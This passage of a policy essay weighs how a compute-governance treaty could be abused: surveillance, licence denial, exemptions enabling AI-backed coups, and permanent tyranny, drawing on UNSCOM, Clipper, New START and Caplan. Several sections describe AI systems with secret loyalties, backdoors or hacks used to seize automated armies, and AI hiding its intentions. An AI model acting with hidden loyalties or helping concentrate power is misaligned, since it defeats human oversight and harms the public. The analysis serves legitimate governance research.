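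States can exploit international inspectors too. UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the Gulf War, borrowed staff and equipment from governments. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had eavesdropped on Iraq's military for about three years, using the commission as cover without its knowledge. The security units that hid Iraq's weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so information that helped inspectors find a missile could also help someone overthrow him. Iraq had long complained of spying, and the reports destroyed much of the commission's remaining credibility. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a body whose staff worked for the UN rather than for their home governments.

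Inspectors in a data centre that did both military and commercial work would face the same conflict. The UN's remedy of employing its own staff would help, and so would equipment that both sides had vetted. The most reliable protection is to collect less. Sastry and colleagues would check the identity only of customers who directly buy very large amounts of computing. They follow a 2023 US order, since revoked, which applied to foreign customers renting enough computing to train a model of 10^26 FLOP. They estimate that this much computing would cost at least $100 million, but the assumptions they list imply about $520 million, so even fewer customers would have to identify themselves than they suggest.

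### The case against a mandated weakness

Building monitoring into chips would create a further danger. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers a mechanism that would examine a chip's computations to check that nobody was misusing a model. He thinks it would be at best "a government-mandated security vulnerability in all frontier AI computing hardware" and at worst a backdoor that let the government watch all the AI computing done on those chips. He also expects it to push some users into an underground market, because people can already run sophisticated models on their own machines.

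Ball cites as evidence a 1994 American law that requires phone companies to build their networks so that the police can tap them with legal authority. He notes that hackers linked to China recently got into American telecommunications systems, partly through this built-in access. Similarly, in Greece in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders switched on functions in Vodafone's equipment that were meant for lawful wiretapping, and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

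The US government also tried to put such access into a chip. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the police decrypt them with legal authorisation. To prevent abuse, two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the access mechanism and still encrypt their calls. Civil-liberties groups and much of the industry opposed the chip, foreign customers had no reason to trust it, and the plan had failed by 1996.

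Clipper failed partly because nobody had to buy it. Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives, so a mandatory mechanism in those chips might succeed, at least until China could supply chips without it. Splitting Clipper's key between two agencies also gave less protection than it seemed to, because both agencies answered to the same president.

Ball's objection about surveillance applies mainly to a chip that inspects the content of its owner's work. A counter that reports only the number of operations would reveal much less, but it would still need firmware that an attacker could subvert, so his objection about security applies to both designs. The separate security processor that Ansari describes comes closest to what Ball fears, since everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through it.

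### Denying chips or licences to opponents

O'Gara and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which a chip performs operations only if it has a valid cryptographic licence, and suggest it for risky projects and untrusted buyers. An official who wanted to silence a critic could leave the critic's renewal unsigned, then blame a safety review when the chips stopped. One person with the signing key could be enough to do this, whereas seizing the machines would require police officers, some of whom might refuse.

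Sastry and colleagues point out that chipmakers could also use remote enforcement to punish breaches of their own terms of service. They see no sign that today's computing providers use their power for political ends, but say that providers may do so in the future.

The risk of abuse depends heavily on whether chips run or stop by default. If a chip stops unless someone renews its licence, an abuser can shut it down by doing nothing. If it runs until someone orders it to stop, the abuser has to issue an order, which a judge can examine and reverse. This second design is easier to evade, though, because an owner could disconnect the chip from the network and never receive the order. Sastry and colleagues also propose legal limits on which controls regulators may use and against whom, and inspectors general inside the agency. These measures would deter officials who feared the courts, but they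 wouldn't deter a government that had the courts under its control.

Governments already deny chips to foreign countries, and such controls can widen quickly. Ball recounts how the United States began in October 2022 with strict limits on a narrow range of products for China. Smuggling and loopholes followed. By January 2025, a little over two years after the first limits, the government had issued a framework covering the most advanced models and large clusters of AI chips in every country. The next administration dropped it that May, so the expansion was reversible.

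### Exempting one state or firm

An exemption from a ban could do the most harm, because the ban would make it valuable. Competitors who might be only months behind in an open race would have stopped, so the exempt developer could keep extending its lead. A single site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at its rated speed, roughly 3,000 times the MIRI draft's limit for everyone else.

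A government might grant the exemption openly, for defence or for safety research, or inspectors might agree to ignore a site. The developer would then train a model far more capable than any other and use it to gain military, economic or political power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI company's executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to its next system, and some of them begin using it to consolidate power. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might talk or back out, but a small group with very capable AI might need hardly anyone else.

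A 2025 study of AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, lists three main risk factors: AI systems that are loyal to their leaders rather than to the law, AI systems with undetected secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI. Whoever captured a treaty could gain that exclusive access by using the treaty to deny powerful AI to everyone else.

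The MIRI draft has some protection against this. The United States and China can each veto decisions, so neither could openly exempt its own project without the other's consent, and a secret exemption would have to get past the other's inspectors. But the two could agree to exempt themselves together. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China about 15 per cent. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres that offer such chips. Gomes warns that limits on downloadable models would make poorer countries more dependent on foreign providers unless alternatives were available. A joint American and Chinese monopoly would create the same dependence on a larger scale, and the countries affected would have no veto.

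Publishing every exemption and giving other countries' inspectors access to exempt sites would both make this harder to do secretly, though neither superpower has an obvious reason to offer that access.

### Using the treaty as cover

A treaty would oblige each government to look for hidden chips on its own territory. A government that wanted to watch its citizens could pass a law letting police collect everyone's electricity records, enter homes, or install software on private computers, and present the law as treaty compliance. Foreign inspectors would have little reason to object, because they would be checking whether the country had searched enough, and excessive searching breaks no compute limit. Unless the treaty also limited what governments could collect, the main obstacles would be the country's own courts, legislators and journalists.

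Surveillance often grows when officials find new uses for data they already hold. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems in six countries, including American number-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and a Chinese system that combines data for policing. They identified several features that help authoritarian practices. One is the use of administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment. Another is that operators ignore a system's rules, which makes human oversight useless. These features appeared in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations.

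Dividing a system among several bodies didn't reliably prevent abuse either. Centralized systems run by security agencies often escaped formal oversight, while in fragmented systems nobody was clearly responsible. However, the researchers deliberately chose systems that classify or watch people, so their study can't show how often governments misuse something like a chip register.

Ball doubts that anyone could enforce worldwide limits on AI without "a global surveillance system over all uses of AI". This worry is fair for rules on how people use AI, but less convincing for a ban on large training runs, which inspectors can enforce for a while by watching a limited number of chips. But a government looking for a pretext could tell the public that wider searches are necessary before they are.

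### Fear as the path to a world state

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, thinks frightened people would accept such searches willingly. He makes the argument in religious terms in the Hoover Institution's *Part II Apocalypse Now*, an interview recorded in October 2024. He interprets the Antichrist as a person or system that rules a single world state. Two novelists of the early 1900s imagined such a ruler but couldn't plausibly explain how he took over, and Thiel thinks modern weapons provide the explanation. The ruler would talk constantly about Armageddon and promise "peace and safety".

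Thiel's argument doesn't depend on the theology. Technology makes human extinction seem possible, and people conclude that only a world authority can prevent it. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, that authority would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Nothing would limit its power, because it would have no rivals and its subjects would have nowhere to escape to. Thiel compares it to an East Germany that nobody could leave. He also thinks people might lose their freedom and suffer the catastrophe anyway. He takes both extinction and the world state seriously, but says people should worry more about the world state because hardly anyone does.

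Thiel has applied this argument to policing compute. In a podcast transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he says global compute governance sounds "even worse" than the AI dangers it is meant to address. According to the same page, he was an early funder of MIRI, which has since drafted the kind of treaty he objects to. He later expanded the argument in four lectures, and Reason (2025) obtained recordings of them.

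The American government's collection of phone records supports part of this. It began when people were afraid, and the government relied on that fear to justify it for years. But the history of nuclear weapons is evidence against the larger claim. Thiel's example of the rhetoric is a 1946 film with the message "one world or none". That year the United States proposed an international authority with control over dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union wouldn't accept it. In the eighty years since, fear of nuclear weapons has led to treaties and inspections, but not to a world government.

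Thiel's claim about keystrokes also leaves out a condition, since inspectors would need that kind of monitoring only if ordinary computers became powerful enough to train or run dangerous AI. The MIRI draft wouldn't create a world state, because two rival governments would each keep a veto. Thiel could reply that it would build much of what a world state would need. That is true of the chip register and the inspectorate, but much less true of the police.

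Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his investments, which include many AI companies. This is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't refute them. Lichtenberg's other criticism is stronger. Thiel and a co-author describe AI safety researchers as unwitting servants of the Antichrist, and nobody can discuss the details of a safety rule in good faith with people they regard that way. Those details matter because a register of large chip clusters is very different from a world state.

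### Letting incumbents shape the rules

Capture in the everyday sense means that companies write their own regulations. Ball explains it with public choice economics, which studies regulators as people with their own incentives. An agency needs technical knowledge that mostly exists inside the companies it regulates, so it asks them for advice, comes to see things their way, and adopts rules that suit them, even if nobody takes a bribe. Under a compute cap, the company with the best model might support a strict ban on training better ones, because its competitors could then never overtake it.

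Ball worries about lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, whose work AI threatens, as well as technology companies. He notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. A central regulator would give all these groups a single place to apply pressure. Lawyers or doctors, for example, might persuade it to require a licensed professional to review anything an AI wrote in their field.

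His alternative is to let several private regulators compete. A government commission would license them, and AI developers could choose to sign up with one. Those that did would be protected from lawsuits over what their customers did with a model. If a regulator was too lax, the commission could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose that protection. This could work for safety standards, where a mistake can be corrected afterwards. It would work much worse for a ban on dangerous training, because one lax regulator could let a forbidden run finish before the commission revoked its licence.

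A company winning favours from the regulator is probably the most likely route and, on its own, the least catastrophic, because higher prices and fewer competitors don't amount to tyranny. It becomes much more dangerous if the favour is an exemption from the cap on computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that leading companies or countries could use a temporary advantage to shape national and international regulation in their favour, which is how a company could get such an exemption.

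### A mandate that stayed narrow

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the best evidence that monitoring need not spread beyond its original subject. Founded in 1957, it now applies safeguards in more than 180 countries. Its powers grew after inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, but they still cover nuclear material and the industry around it. Nobody has shown that a government used IAEA safeguards to watch its general public.

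Several features of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections have helped keep them from being turned to authoritarian ends. An account of a country's uranium reveals very little about anything else. The agency has no police and can only report violations to its members and the UN. Countries can refuse particular inspectors, and the agency's 35-member board includes rivals who would notice if it began working for one of them.

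Iran has repeatedly accused the International Atomic Energy Agency of passing information to its enemies, which the agency denies. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Whether or not the accusation is true, a list of sensitive sites is useful to someone planning to bomb them, and a register of large data centres would be useful in the same way.

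New uses for monitoring data can also be harmless. The worldwide network that monitors for nuclear tests now sends data to tsunami warning centres. This is uncontroversial because its sensors pick up explosions and earthquakes rather than conversations.

A compute treaty could resemble either the IAEA or the phone programme, depending on what its inspectors collected. Chip counts and locations are much like uranium accounts, but customer records and logs of what the chips are used for are more like phone records, because people use computers in almost every part of their lives. Sastry and colleagues make a similar point about privacy, and recommend excluding consumer hardware and non-AI chips from the controls as far as possible.

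### Authoritarian states already have stronger tools

A government that already has cameras in the streets and access to everyone's phone would learn little about its citizens from a register of data centres. It also doesn't need a treaty to get better tools for controlling them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) suggests that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before the unrest could put pressure on the government.

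This is a good reply for countries that are already authoritarian, where chip records would add little to domestic surveillance and the police hardly need a treaty as an excuse to expand it. But it is a poor reply for democracies, where the law still keeps the police from seeing much of this information and a treaty could provide a reason to change that. It also doesn't address the risk that licences or exemptions could be used to shut down a company's data centre in another country or leave one government with the only advanced AI, which surveillance cameras can't do.

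### Checks that reveal only compliance

Sastry and colleagues hope that new technology will let regulators learn only whether a computation obeyed the rules. The answer could be a simple yes or no. If such checks worked, they would produce almost no information for officials to read or thieves to steal.

The protection depends on who chooses the questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so an inspector who could ask anything, as often as they liked, could eventually learn a great deal about the owner's business. The designers would therefore have to fix the questions in advance, limit how often anyone could ask them, and make the list difficult to change.

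With those limits, this is the best protection against someone reading what others compute. It also makes the treaty a weaker excuse for domestic surveillance, at least at declared sites, though the police could still claim to be searching for undeclared ones. It does little to stop people from being denied computing power, because a chip that reveals one bit can still have an off switch. It also doesn't prevent exemptions or rules written by incumbents, since a project can pass the check by obeying corrupt rules.

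### Control shared between rivals

Another safeguard is to require several parties to agree before a chip can do certain kinds of work. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would start a large job only after all the parties had signed it cryptographically, and compare this with nuclear weapon locks that need more than one authorised person to open. If the parties are rivals, an abuser would have to persuade people with strong reasons to refuse.

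But requiring more signatures makes it easier to block legitimate work. Suppose five independent bodies each hold a key, and each has a 10 per cent chance of falling under the same abuser's control.

| Signatures needed for a large job | Chance the abuser can approve a forbidden job | Chance the abuser can block a legal one |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
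| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures are invented, and they assume that the bodies fail independently, which was not true of Clipper's two keyholders. But they show why a majority rule may be safer than unanimity if both kinds of abuse matter. Sastry and colleagues note that a veto could give "enormous power" to everyone who has one.

Two parties can't settle a disagreement by majority vote. If both the United States and China had to approve a job, either could stop the other's work, which may be why a state would refuse to put such locks on its own chips. The MIRI draft gives inspectors from both countries this veto over training runs between its two thresholds.

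Shared control is therefore the best response to an exemption for one superpower, and it makes denial easier. But it doesn't protect third countries from a deal between the keyholders. It also does very little for people whose own government uses the treaty as cover, since a foreign rival has no particular reason to defend their privacy and may be doing the same at home.

### Unrestrained AI and seizures of power

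The remaining reply is that leaving AI unregulated could threaten freedom more than monitoring would. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI could weaken this check by automating much of the security forces. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that someone could gain control of an automated army through hidden backdoors or hacking, as well as by political means. All of this could happen without a treaty. If a ban on large training runs kept such systems from existing, it would deny a future dictator one of the most effective tools for holding power.

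That reply addresses the whole case against policing compute rather than any one route, and its strength depends on how evenly the ban applies. If the ban stopped everyone, officials would still have a register, some licences and perhaps an off switch, which are dangerous but less powerful than a loyal army of machines. But if one party were secretly exempt, it would have that army, and the ban would have disarmed everyone who might have resisted it.

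A ban would also leave existing AI in place, so governments could still use today's models for surveillance. The police systems that Sania and colleagues studied did not need superintelligence. The reply therefore does little to reassure someone whose government is using the treaty to justify searching homes.

Policing compute lowers the overall risk of a seizure of power only if it prevents more seizures than it makes possible. Suppose unrestrained AI carried a 10 per cent chance of one, and a treaty would halve that. The treaty would then reduce the total risk only if it added less than 5 percentage points of new risk itself. Nobody has good estimates of any of these numbers. But negotiators can affect how much risk the treaty adds, starting with the exemption clause, because under a ban with no lawful exceptions, an aspiring dictator would have to hide the whole project from a rival's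 inspectors.

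## Whether such a system could become permanent

A captured monitoring system would be much worse if nobody could ever regain control of it. The American phone-records programme ended after 14 years, but critics of compute policing often warn of something permanent. They may mean that governments would never lift a ban on advanced AI, or that a tyranny built on enforcing the ban would never fall. People often treat these outcomes as one, though either could happen without the other.

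### A permanent ban and a permanent tyranny

| | People can still replace the government | Nobody can remove the government |
|---|---|---|
| **The ban ends** | Researchers make AI safe, or countries abandon the treaty | A regime lifts the ban for itself and uses the new AI to stay in power |
| **The ban lasts** | AI joins human cloning among the things most countries forbid | A regime rules through the enforcement system and keeps the ban as its excuse |

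Many countries have prohibited human cloning for decades without becoming tyrannies. A dictator who seized the enforcement system might soon exempt his own projects from the ban, because advanced AI would be more useful to him than the ban.

Longtermists, who think today's decisions should give heavy weight to the vast number of people who may live in the future, count a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe even if it kills nobody. Bostrom defines such a catastrophe as either the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent blighting" of its potential. A cruel regime that fell after fifty years would not qualify, because people could recover and build something better. One that lasted as long as humanity would rule nearly everyone yet to be born. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* draws on the philosopher Toby Ord, who calls such an outcome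 an unrecoverable dystopia.

A ban that nobody ever lifted could also qualify, if people needed superintelligence to achieve most of their potential. A long ban that eventually ended would be very different. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023), who is not the Peter Barnett who works at MIRI, recounts Bostrom's calculation that delaying technological development by more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by one percentage point. Matthew Barnett objects that this reasoning treats people alive today as replaceable. Even a fifty-year ban would harm them greatly, he argues, because they would lose the wealth and medical cures that AI might have brought them.

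### What has ended totalitarian regimes

Bostrom calls a world government a single point of failure because a bad one might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. The economist Bryan Caplan examines this risk in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. Totalitarian regimes try to remake how people think and behave, while most dictatorships settle for obedience. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century didn't last long, and Caplan asks whether that was inevitable or a matter of luck.

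He thinks it was mostly luck. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war, and Hitler's own generals had wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Communist rule was most secure when conditions were worst. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, through famines that killed millions. Their systems softened afterwards because the next leaders were less willing to sacrifice lives to maintain them. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers work largely for themselves, and Gorbachev began reforms that he could not control.

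Succession was therefore the weak point, and outside rivals made it weaker because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and some lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea has, but it would then miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind countries that might one day overthrow it. A totalitarian world government would avoid both problems, since its officials would have no other country to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable.

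He doubts that better surveillance alone would make such a regime last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main danger to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. He worries more about technology that could identify such sceptics or stop people from becoming sceptical, such as brain scans, mood-altering drugs and genetic screening, and about treatments that would keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

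Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits these are guesses, and in a 2008 post for Econlib, an economics website, he says he has never lost a night's sleep over the scenario. But the gap between his two conditional figures shows how much he thinks the risk depends on whether any countries remain outside the regime.

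A compute treaty wouldn't reduce the number of countries, so on its own it needn't move the estimate far from 0.1 per cent. But Caplan worries that a world environmental agency could end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because the environment affects so much of the economy, and eventually become a political union. An agency with real power over AI could grow in the same way. The European Union began as a narrower economic project, although Britain's departure in 2020 shows that members of such a union can still leave.

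Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect better against a totalitarian one than no world government would. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically, and that the danger is what it might become. A reader of Econlib (2005), where Caplan had summarised the chapter, also objected that a world government would have no foreign enemy to use as a pretext for emergency powers. That is reasonable, but a hidden AI project could serve as a pretext just as well, because nobody could prove that none existed.

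Caplan also notes that ordinary authoritarian governments have often lasted a long time. Many of them keep their citizens reasonably prosperous, so officials who travel abroad are less likely to lose faith. A government that used chip controls to stay in office would probably be this milder kind, so the checks that ended totalitarian regimes would be less likely to remove it.

### Institutions that no longer depend on people

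Caplan says little about AI in his chapter. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can, would solve the problem of succession much more completely than brain scans or longer lives.

Human institutions drift because their members die, forget what the founders wanted, or come to disagree with it. An AI's goals are stored as data, so its operators could keep many copies in different places, compare them regularly, and correct any that had changed. If people disagreed about what the founders meant, they could restart an early copy and ask it. AI could also do the work of soldiers, police and officials, so nobody would need to persuade a new generation to carry on. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution built this way could pursue almost any set of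 goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions, as long as it was strong enough to defeat outside threats. They think it could become that strong if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up.

This argument is about what would be technically possible, not what is likely. It also depends on AI reliably pursuing the goals it is given. If MIRI is right that nobody can control a superintelligence, a dictator couldn't either, and trying to build one might kill everyone, including him.

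The idea is also largely untested. Holden Karnofsky, who did much to popularise it, calls his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, where he could cite only informal notes by Riedel. The later paper is much more thorough, but it has no direct evidence to draw on because no institution has ever run on AGI. 80,000 Hours considers lasting totalitarianism not particularly likely, since a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world.

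### Why a temporary pause might not end

Matthew Barnett gives a 10 to 50 per cent chance that governments will delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end date. This isn't the chance of a permanent ban, because it includes restrictions that eventually end.

He expects that governments would extend a temporary pause by default. Officials would want proof that it was safe to resume, and he doesn't see how anyone could prove that a new AI isn't hiding its intentions. People worried about their jobs might join those worried about safety. Resuming would also get more frightening over time, because whoever resumed first would have better hardware and methods. At the growth rates in the earlier worked example (1.3 times a year for computing per dollar, and 1.5 for methods under research restrictions), the same training budget would buy about 800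 times as much effective computing after a decade. The MIRI draft would slow this growth by restricting chip design as well, but probably wouldn't stop it.

Barnett's historical examples include both temporary and lasting restrictions. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and the American government ended its 2014 pause on funding research that makes viruses more dangerous. In 2011, however, Germany suspended some of its nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident and went on to close its whole nuclear industry. Germany had already planned to give up nuclear power before postponing the closures in 2010, so the accident revived an old policy. Barnett also cites the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests as one that became permanent, but this example is less convincing because the Soviet Union broke the moratorium in 1961, and the 1963 treaty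 was a new agreement that covered fewer tests.

Barnett argues that because training keeps getting cheaper, a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require "a global police state", though he is uncertain about this. He says countries would have a huge incentive to defect, and notes that governments can't even stop one another from becoming tax havens. Eventually ordinary people could train dangerous models, and stopping them would mean policing research that most people now consider free speech. He accepts that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but thinks the evidence for such a catastrophe is too weak to justify a police state. He also warns that distrust and corruption could outlast the pause, much as decades of communism still affect how people in eastern Germany vote.

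The researcher Nora Belrose opposes a pause, arguing that governments probably couldn't establish an effective global one and that, even if they could, the machinery needed to enforce it would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. Belrose doesn't develop the second argument at length and relies largely on Matthew Barnett's essay for it.

The falling cost of training supports part of this argument, since it would eventually defeat a ban that relied on counting large groups of chips. But a narrow ban is then likely to end by itself, and only a ban that governments were determined to keep by any means would lead to the police state. The danger is greatest if governments still believe, when narrow enforcement fails, that lifting the ban would kill everyone, because sincerely believing that would justify almost any measure.

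### Whether surveillance states make the future safer

Maxwell Tabarrok argues that even someone who cared only about existential risk should oppose a global surveillance state. To prevent catastrophes for centuries, such a state would have to stay in power that long. It would have reason to crush dissent, blame unpopular groups for its failures, and suppress any new industry whose owners might challenge it. This could block protective inventions, such as better vaccines. The state would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself.

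Tabarrok adds that having the power to solve a problem doesn't give a government a reason to solve it. Many governments pay farmers to do things that harm everyone else, because the farmers are well organised and the victims aren't. A world state would answer to the same sort of interests. Caplan gives another reason to doubt that a world state would keep people safe, because subordinates in totalitarian regimes are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan concedes that such regimes can be very effective once they take a danger seriously, as the speed of the Soviet atomic bomb project showed.

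One reader replied to Tabarrok that strong surveillance might be needed only during an unusually dangerous period. Tabarrok answered that this works only if people have a reliable way to take the powers back afterwards, and that nobody has described one. This is his best point, and it also applies to a compute treaty. His other points mostly concern a world state that watches everyone. They are weak objections to a registry of AI chips run by rival governments, but they become stronger if the monitoring spreads to private computers and their users.

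### How small the chance of ending would have to be

If a regime has the same chance p of ending each year, its chance of lasting n years is

(1 − p)^n

| Chance of ending each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | Almost none | 10 years |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 10,000 years |

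A regime with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year would outlive most of the people born under it, but would almost certainly end within a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting the thousand years in Caplan's scenario, it would have to reduce its yearly chance of ending to about 0.07 per cent.

Real regimes are more likely to end at some times than at others, especially when a leader dies. Suppose power changes hands every 20 years and each change carries a 20 per cent chance that the system collapses or reforms. Its chance of surviving five changes in a century is 0.8^5, or 33 per cent. If better screening of successors cut the risk at each change to 2 per cent, the chance of surviving all five would be 90 per cent. That is about the same effect as cutting a constant yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

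No regime with a constant yearly chance of ending can last for ever, however small the chance. Permanence requires the chance to keep falling. If it began at 1 per cent a year and halved every century, the regime would have about a 13 per cent chance of never ending. A new tyranny could therefore start out insecure and still become permanent, if it survived long enough to become more secure and then kept doing so. This is why machines that could guard it without ageing or changing their minds matter so much to the argument.

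### What a compute treaty could add

Most parts of a compute treaty, such as a list of data centres or a limit of 10^24 FLOP, would do little to keep a government in power, because they wouldn't determine who leads next or stop an army from changing sides. Some features could make a bad regime last longer, though.

Caplan expects a closed regime to stagnate, fall behind its rivals and eventually lose to them. A worldwide cap on AI would slow this process, because the rivals couldn't use more advanced AI to pull ahead. They could still overtake the regime in other ways, so the cap wouldn't stop the process entirely.

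The treaty would also give governments a reason to want one another to survive. If the United States relied on China's rulers to keep dangerous chips under control, it might hesitate to support anyone trying to overthrow them. Something similar happened as the Soviet Union broke up. In August 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism", while his government was worried about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons. Ukraine voted for independence that December anyway, so foreign support can't always save a regime.

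Reliable lie detectors, which the AI Futures Project hopes will eventually help verify its Plan A, would be more dangerous. They could expose Caplan's secret sceptics. A ruler could require every candidate for high office to pass a loyalty test, which might have kept Gorbachev from power. The detectors could also reveal a secret AI project, so negotiators would have to decide whether the extra assurance was worth spreading a tool so useful to tyrants.

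Voting rules could make the ban hard to end. If the American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI draft covered a decision to lift the ban, either government could keep it in force against the wishes of all the others. A ban on research would have a similar effect, because people who wanted to show that a new kind of AI was safe might not be allowed to build or study it.

### What happened when New START expired

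One argument against permanence is that treaties are fragile. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Its inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

Nothing has replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of a handshake deal between the United States and Russia to avoid drastic steps for six months while they talked. After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main provisions for a time, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two sides were not talking. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun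 "yesterday" (DeCamp (2026), *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published in November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Trump, Xi and Putin had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but this statement of intent limits no weapons.

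A treaty between rivals probably wouldn't easily become permanent. If the United States and China each had a 2 per cent chance of leaving a compute treaty in any year, independently of the other, the treaty would have only a 13 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. This should also worry the treaty's supporters, because MIRI thinks it could be decades before the ban can safely end.

But New START was unusually easy to leave. It bound only two countries, and no one punished them for letting it lapse. Under the MIRI draft, a country that left could face export controls and sanctions, and eventually action to disrupt its AI projects.

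Ending a treaty also doesn't repeal the laws that governments passed to carry it out. Britain introduced wartime identity cards in 1939 for three purposes, and by 1950 officials were using them for 39. The government abolished them only in 1952, nearly seven years after the war, following a court case about a motorist who had refused to show his. Chip registers and powers to search for hidden computers could outlast a compute treaty in the same way. It is mildly encouraging that a free country eventually got rid of the cards, but a dictatorship would have had no such court case.

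### Sunset clauses

Negotiators could include a sunset clause, so that a ban would expire on a set date if governments did nothing or couldn't agree. If renewing the ban required the votes of both superpowers, either could end it by withholding its vote, whereas either could keep it going if ending it required both votes.

New START was limited to ten years plus one extension of up to five, which the American and Russian presidents used in 2021. The treaty expired when the extension ended. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

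The American phone-records programme shows that a sunset clause works much better if people can find out what they are being asked to renew. The part of the Patriot Act that the government later used to justify the programme was originally due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed it several times. The public didn't know how the government was using the law, so there was little pressure to let it lapse. After Snowden revealed the programme, the next expiry date, in June 2015, forced Congress to vote while people were angry, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The remaining power expired in 2020.

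Giving the ban itself an early expiry date would be risky if its supporters are right about superintelligence. Each renewal would give one side a chance to extract concessions, and both might secretly prepare to race in case the vote failed. Negotiators could instead let powers that affect the public, such as searches of homes or access to cloud customers' records, expire every two or three years, while the chip register continued for longer. This would give opponents regular chances to act before a government escaped the control of its courts and legislature, but it wouldn't stop one that already had.

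Setting conditions for ending the ban is harder than setting an end date. Scher and colleagues leave the conditions open, and Matthew Barnett may be right that nobody could meet a demand for proof of safety. Plan A comes closer to a real exit because it lets companies keep building better models under a rising limit, so researchers can study the systems they are trying to make safe, whereas under a total halt they would have to guess how those systems behave.

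### Whether a halt would prevent lock-in

Supporters of a halt can also reply that the argument that a tyranny could last millions of years depends on AI that a halt would keep anyone from building. Rulers would still die, and their successors might not share their views. A halt that applied to everyone would therefore make the worst kind of lock-in much less likely, even if it gave governments some new powers.

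Governments could sort surveillance data with existing AI models, which a halt would leave in place. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 170,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 people. Today's AI could search a population's messages with a small fraction of that staff.

The Stasi also shows why sorting messages faster might not be enough to keep a regime in power. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces didn't fire on them. A month later the Berlin Wall opened. The regime knew a great deal about its opponents, but it no longer had Soviet troops to rely on or enough people willing to shoot. Faster sorting wouldn't have changed either problem, which supports Caplan's view that surveillance alone does little to make a regime last.

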